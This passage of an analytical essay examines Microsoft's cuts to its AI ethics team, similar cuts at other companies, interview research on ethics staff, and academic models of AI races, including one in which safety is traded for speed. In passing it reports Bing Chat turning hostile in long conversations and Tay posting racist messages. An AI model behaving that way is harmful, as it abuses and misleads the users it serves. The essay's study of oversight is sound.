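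According to the paper for the UK summit, experts carried out several rounds of red teaming on the finished application, and other testers looked for problems that could arise from innocent use. Microsoft developed ways to measure harmful content, unsupported answers and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules. It also automated part of the measurement so that staff could repeat it whenever the product changed.

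Both accounts come from Microsoft and neither includes results, but they make it hard to argue that the company skipped safety work to beat Google. More likely, its staff tested the wrong thing. They could measure whether the search results supported an answer, but Mehdi's remark suggests that they had not thought enough about long, personal conversations, such as one in which a user stays for two hours and talks about his marriage.

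### What the cuts could have caused

Microsoft launched Bing Chat a month before it eliminated the team in March, so the layoff cannot have caused the hostile conversations or the missed complaints from India. It could only have affected later work, such as improvements to Bing Chat and new products.

The October cut is a more plausible cause. It removed most of the team four months before the launch, while Microsoft was still deciding what to test. The main oversight concerned how people would behave with the product, which the team's user researchers specialised in. A larger team might have watched volunteers hold long conversations with the chatbot, or followed up on complaints from the Indian trial.

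But there are reasons to doubt that it would have made the difference. The remaining members met the Bing group every day, and the concerns they recorded after launch did not include hostility in long conversations. Most of the colleagues who had left the team were still at Microsoft, and some may have worked on the same products. Reading a support forum also doesn't require an ethics specialist. Nobody can know how the launch would have gone with a team of 30, and there is no close comparison. Microsoft's earlier chatbot, Tay, began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, before the team took shape, but it was a much simpler system that the company put on Twitter, where anyone could provoke it.

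The cut matters less where employees had already identified the risk. They warned about artists' names and about false answers in search, and both times Microsoft released the product without doing all they asked. Even OpenAI, which had far more leverage over Microsoft than any internal adviser, could not stop the test in India. More staff might have found more problems, but they would still have needed the authority to hold back a release. Ethics and Society lacked that authority before October 2022 and would have lacked it in 2023 even if Microsoft had kept every member.

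## Evidence from other companies and from research

People who cite the layoff often have a wider argument about the AI industry in mind. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Rivals pushed Microsoft to release AI products faster.
2. That pressure led Microsoft to cut Ethics and Society.
3. The cut reduced the company's safety capacity.
4. Other companies face the same pressure and will do the same.

Few critics have made all four claims together. Redmond Channel Partner stated flatly, the day after the story broke, that the team was cut largely because of pressure from Nadella and Scott. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Ars Technica that the decision was short-sighted. Timnit Gebru, who once helped lead Google's ethical AI team, criticised the whole industry in the Washington Post article that Prasashan republished. She said companies "just want to win the race"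 and treat anyone doing anything else as useless. She had come to regard their internal ethics work as window dressing.

In *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, published in Fortune, Meyer (2023) wrote that it was easy to see the layoff as the removal of friction at a time of frantic competition. But he also noted that technology companies everywhere were laying people off, and that jobs that looked redundant were obvious targets. He would say for certain only that the decision sent a dispiriting message.

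Gebru's own career complicates her explanation, since a company can evidently turn against its ethics staff without a race to release chatbots. Google ousted her in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, and later dismissed two other AI researchers over critical papers.

Montgomery's recorded remarks support the claims about Microsoft's motives, at least for the October 2022 cut. The claims about lost safety capacity and about other companies need other evidence.

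### How much a central team can do

Meyer asked Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, how long Microsoft's remaining arrangements would last. Bryson had visited the company some years earlier and found ethical principles embedded across it. She thought this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team. Microsoft's responsible AI staff grew over the following year, so the arrangement did not collapse, but Bryson was also concerned about the loss of the central team.

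Two interview studies describe what ethics teams could and couldn't do. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and observed industry talks and workshops in 2022. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies. They held the interviews from February to July 2023, some of them just after the Microsoft layoff. They cited press coverage of that layoff as a sign of how unstable these jobs were, so they also interviewed people who had recently left the field.

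Both groups of researchers found that ethics staff had little authority over products. Product managers controlled the time and money, and launch dates took priority. One director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

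A scientist who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues had joined work on a major launch three months beforehand. The ethics team was told "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think", and then told to do its best. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Staff found it much easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed. One team built a fairness measure into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, but couldn't make product teams act on the results. At several companies, people working on generative AI said that staff had known before release about problems that later made the news. Some problems went unfixed because the product team had other priorities, and others because staff had not yet seen how the public would use the product and disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

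Three arguments tended to persuade product teams: that the law required a change, that it would improve the product, or that the company was in the middle of a public crisis. Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics", meaning work that covers what regulators and customers are likely to notice and little else. The Ethics and Society team seems to have been trying to work within these limits when it warned, in its memo on Bing Image Creator, of damage to Microsoft's brand.

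If ethics teams had so little authority, eliminating one removes less protection than you might expect from its name. But staff who can't give orders depend on knowing the right people, and a reorganisation breaks those connections. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations were one of the main obstacles to ethics work. One intern had three bosses in three months and struggled to find out what the company had already tried. Microsoft's October transfers could therefore have reduced its safety capacity even though the staff kept their jobs.

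A central team can also build things that no product group would build for itself. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had developed measurement tools and filters for harmful content and made them available across the company. A specialist working on one product has less reason to build tools for the whole company.

But the interviews also give Microsoft's side some support. Members of central teams spent much of their time looking for product groups willing to work with them, and often arrived too late to change a design. Ahlawat and colleagues recommended that ethics staff and product teams share formal goals. Embedded staff could share goals with a product team more easily, if someone senior counted them when judging the team's performance.

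These findings describe past practice, because several companies, including Microsoft, have since introduced more formal reviews. The samples were also slanted, as they consisted mainly of ethics staff, who naturally notice when colleagues ignore them. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Neither group of researchers compared a company's products before and after it cut a team, so the interviews show how a cut could do damage, but not how much damage Microsoft's did.

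### Cuts at other companies

Microsoft was one of several technology companies that cut ethics staff in 2022 and 2023. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) and the Post article give most of the details.

| Company | Date | Staff affected | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | Summer 2022 | One of its few full-time specialists in machine-learning fairness | Company-wide layoffs |
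| Meta | September 2022 | Responsible Innovation team, about 20 people | Most moved to product teams |
| Twitter | November 2022 | All but one of a team of 18 | New owner cut three-quarters of the workforce |
| Twitch, owned by Amazon | March 2023 | A team of a handful of people | About 400 of 2,500 employees lost their jobs |
| Google | By March 2023 | Unknown number | Google called the report inaccurate |

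The cuts at Snap, Meta and Twitter came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so they weren't a response to it. That makes them weaker evidence that companies in a race get rid of their ethics staff. Microsoft's October cut also came before the release, but Microsoft already had a new OpenAI model that it was in a hurry to sell. There is no comparable evidence about the other three companies.

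Twitter's cut had the most obvious cause, Elon Musk's purchase of the company. According to Bove, the ethics team knew beforehand that Musk meant to eliminate the team. Its members rushed to publish months of research before he took over. The team had done useful work, including fixing an image-cropping algorithm that appeared to favour white faces and offering prizes to outsiders who found bias in Twitter's systems. Musk dismissed its members within a week of becoming chief executive, as he began to dismantle much of the company.

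Twitch's explanation of where the work would go was closer to Microsoft's. Its team had studied whether the algorithms that recommend streamers to viewers were fair. After the cut, every team working on AI products became accountable for bias, according to a source in Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff raising safety concerns*, a copy of a Financial Times report. But a former member of the Twitch team told the Post that other employees who had worked on the problem as part of their jobs had moved to different subjects. If both sources were right, fewer people at Twitch were working on bias even though more were responsible for it. Microsoft, by contrast, said it had moved specialists into its product groups.

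### The cost-cutting explanation

The main rival explanation is that companies were saving money. Technology companies laid off tens of thousands of people in this period, and only dozens of them worked on AI ethics, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*.

Some ethics teams fared much worse than those totals indicate. Twitter cut about 94 percent of its team, compared with 75 percent of its whole workforce. Twitch eliminated its entire team while cutting 16 percent of its staff. These cases are only weak evidence that companies singled out ethics work, because reporters wrote about the teams that disappeared and had little reason to write about those that survived. A team of five is also easier to eliminate than a department of 500.

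Companies eliminated whole teams of AI engineers too. VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter’s AI and ML layoffs matter* reported that when Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022, it dismissed an entire 50-person research group called Probability. Some of its members worked to make machine learning more efficient, and others applied AI to chip design. A company cutting only what slowed its AI products would have had good reason to keep the group.

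Rumman Chowdhury, whose Twitter team Elon Musk cut, thought companies saw AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center". She expected this view to be expensive in the long run, but said many companies were thinking only about the short term. She also saw advantages in embedding ethics work in product teams rather than keeping it in a separate team.

Her first point helps explain why money and competition are so hard to separate. An ethics team's best work prevents harm, and nobody can enter a harm that never happened in a budget. The team therefore looks like an expense when money is short and a delay when a rival is close behind. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed complained of both pressures, saying they feared for their jobs in a weak economy and saw product managers rushing to add generative AI. One interviewee had taken over some of a dismissed colleague's work as a volunteer.

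OpenAI, which had started the race, told the Post in March 2023 that it was expanding its teams for policy research, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), and trust and safety. Microsoft enlarged its responsible AI staff later that year. If competition alone drove the cuts, the companies at the front of the race should have cut the most. These figures and statements are not the best evidence, because they come from companies with reputations to protect, but they count against the prediction that a company in a race will keep shrinking its safety staff.

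Competition may have reduced the influence of ethics staff more than their numbers, since a company can move faster without laying anyone off. Current and former employees of Google and Facebook told the Post that companies that used to move cautiously and take advice from internal teams about the social effects of new products were now speeding up to match their rivals.

### Academic arguments about competition

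Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, named this loss of influence "ethics suppression." He uses the term for companies whose formal ethical oversight has little effect on their decisions. It differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible. Under ethics suppression the commitment may be sincere, but reviewers lack the time or authority to act on it.

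Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company documents, press reports and academic work. He coded the material by hand under five headings: ethics structures, their authority, competitive pressure, employees' ability to raise concerns, and the outcome. He concluded that competition could weaken oversight even in companies with well-developed rules.

Frimpong's design can't isolate competition as the cause. He chose companies that were already under heavy competitive pressure and had documented controversies over ethics or governance, so he had no comparison company with little pressure or no such controversies. He also worked alone, and acknowledged that another researcher might read the same documents differently.

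Some of the evidence predates the current AI race. Frimpong cites a 2019 article as evidence of cuts to ethics work at Google, but the article covers a different event with a different cause, in which the company scrapped an outside advisory board after employees protested.

Frimpong writes that evidence of conflict over governance is "less visible" at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI. He does not mention the layoff of Ethics and Society, the obvious example, and relies instead on the company's rulebook, its partnership with OpenAI and the rapid spread of its Copilot products. He therefore has little evidence from Microsoft for his conclusion that established rules do not protect a company from ethics suppression. The concept also fits Microsoft only partly, because Ethics and Society lost staff and access but never had the power to stop a product.

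*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also used Microsoft as an example of competition undercutting safety. Its discussion of the corporate AI race quoted the Schillace email and Nadella's remark at the launch of the new Bing, "A race starts today", but did not use the layoff. This evidence shows that Microsoft's leaders thought they were in a race, but it shows little about how the race affected the company's safety staff.

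Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of harm from other industries. Ford rushed out the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear collision, because foreign manufacturers were taking its customers. Union Carbide cut spending on maintenance and training at its pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, as profits fell, before a gas leak there killed thousands in 1984. Bhopal is the more useful comparison here because it suggests that cost-cutting and competition need not be separate explanations. Competition can reduce profits, and lower profits can lead a company to spend less on safety.

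*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, formalizes this logic as a race between teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them, and a disaster at 0. Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses s, the other team can win with a safety level just below s − d, and prefers to do so whenever s − d exceeds (1 − e)s. The leader therefore can't go above s = d/e without losing. With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster, although both teams would rather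 avoid one. Microsoft's case meets some of the model's assumptions, since it had a strong rival in Google and its executives wanted speed enough to break up an ethics team. But search doesn't have a single winner, and Microsoft could profit from even a small gain in market share. Microsoft could also recover from Bing Chat's failures by limiting conversations a few days later, whereas the model's disaster is far more serious. Finally, the model assumes that safety slows a team down, and nobody has shown that keeping the last seven members of Ethics and Society would have delayed a release.

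### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Demand for ethics specialists appears to have fallen in some places. The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* reported in 2025 that Lisa Talia Moretti, an academic in the UK who advised businesses on using AI, had found that jobs in her field had collapsed. Her clients were mostly companies adopting AI, so her experience is only indirect evidence about the companies that build it.

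OpenAI is a better test, because it is one of Microsoft's closest counterparts and said in 2023 that its safety teams were growing. In February 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team, according to a TechCrunch report that Frimpong cites. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July after less than a year, without a public announcement. The Financial Times article *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* lists her departure among several within a few weeks, including that of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

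These events support the claim that other companies will follow Microsoft, although a resignation is weaker evidence than a closure because a company can hire a replacement. General layoffs are also a less convincing explanation than they were in early 2023, when the whole industry was cutting jobs. However, OpenAI hired Bakalar, previously Meta's chief ethicist, in August 2025, so it was still recruiting for ethics work nearly three years after it released ChatGPT.
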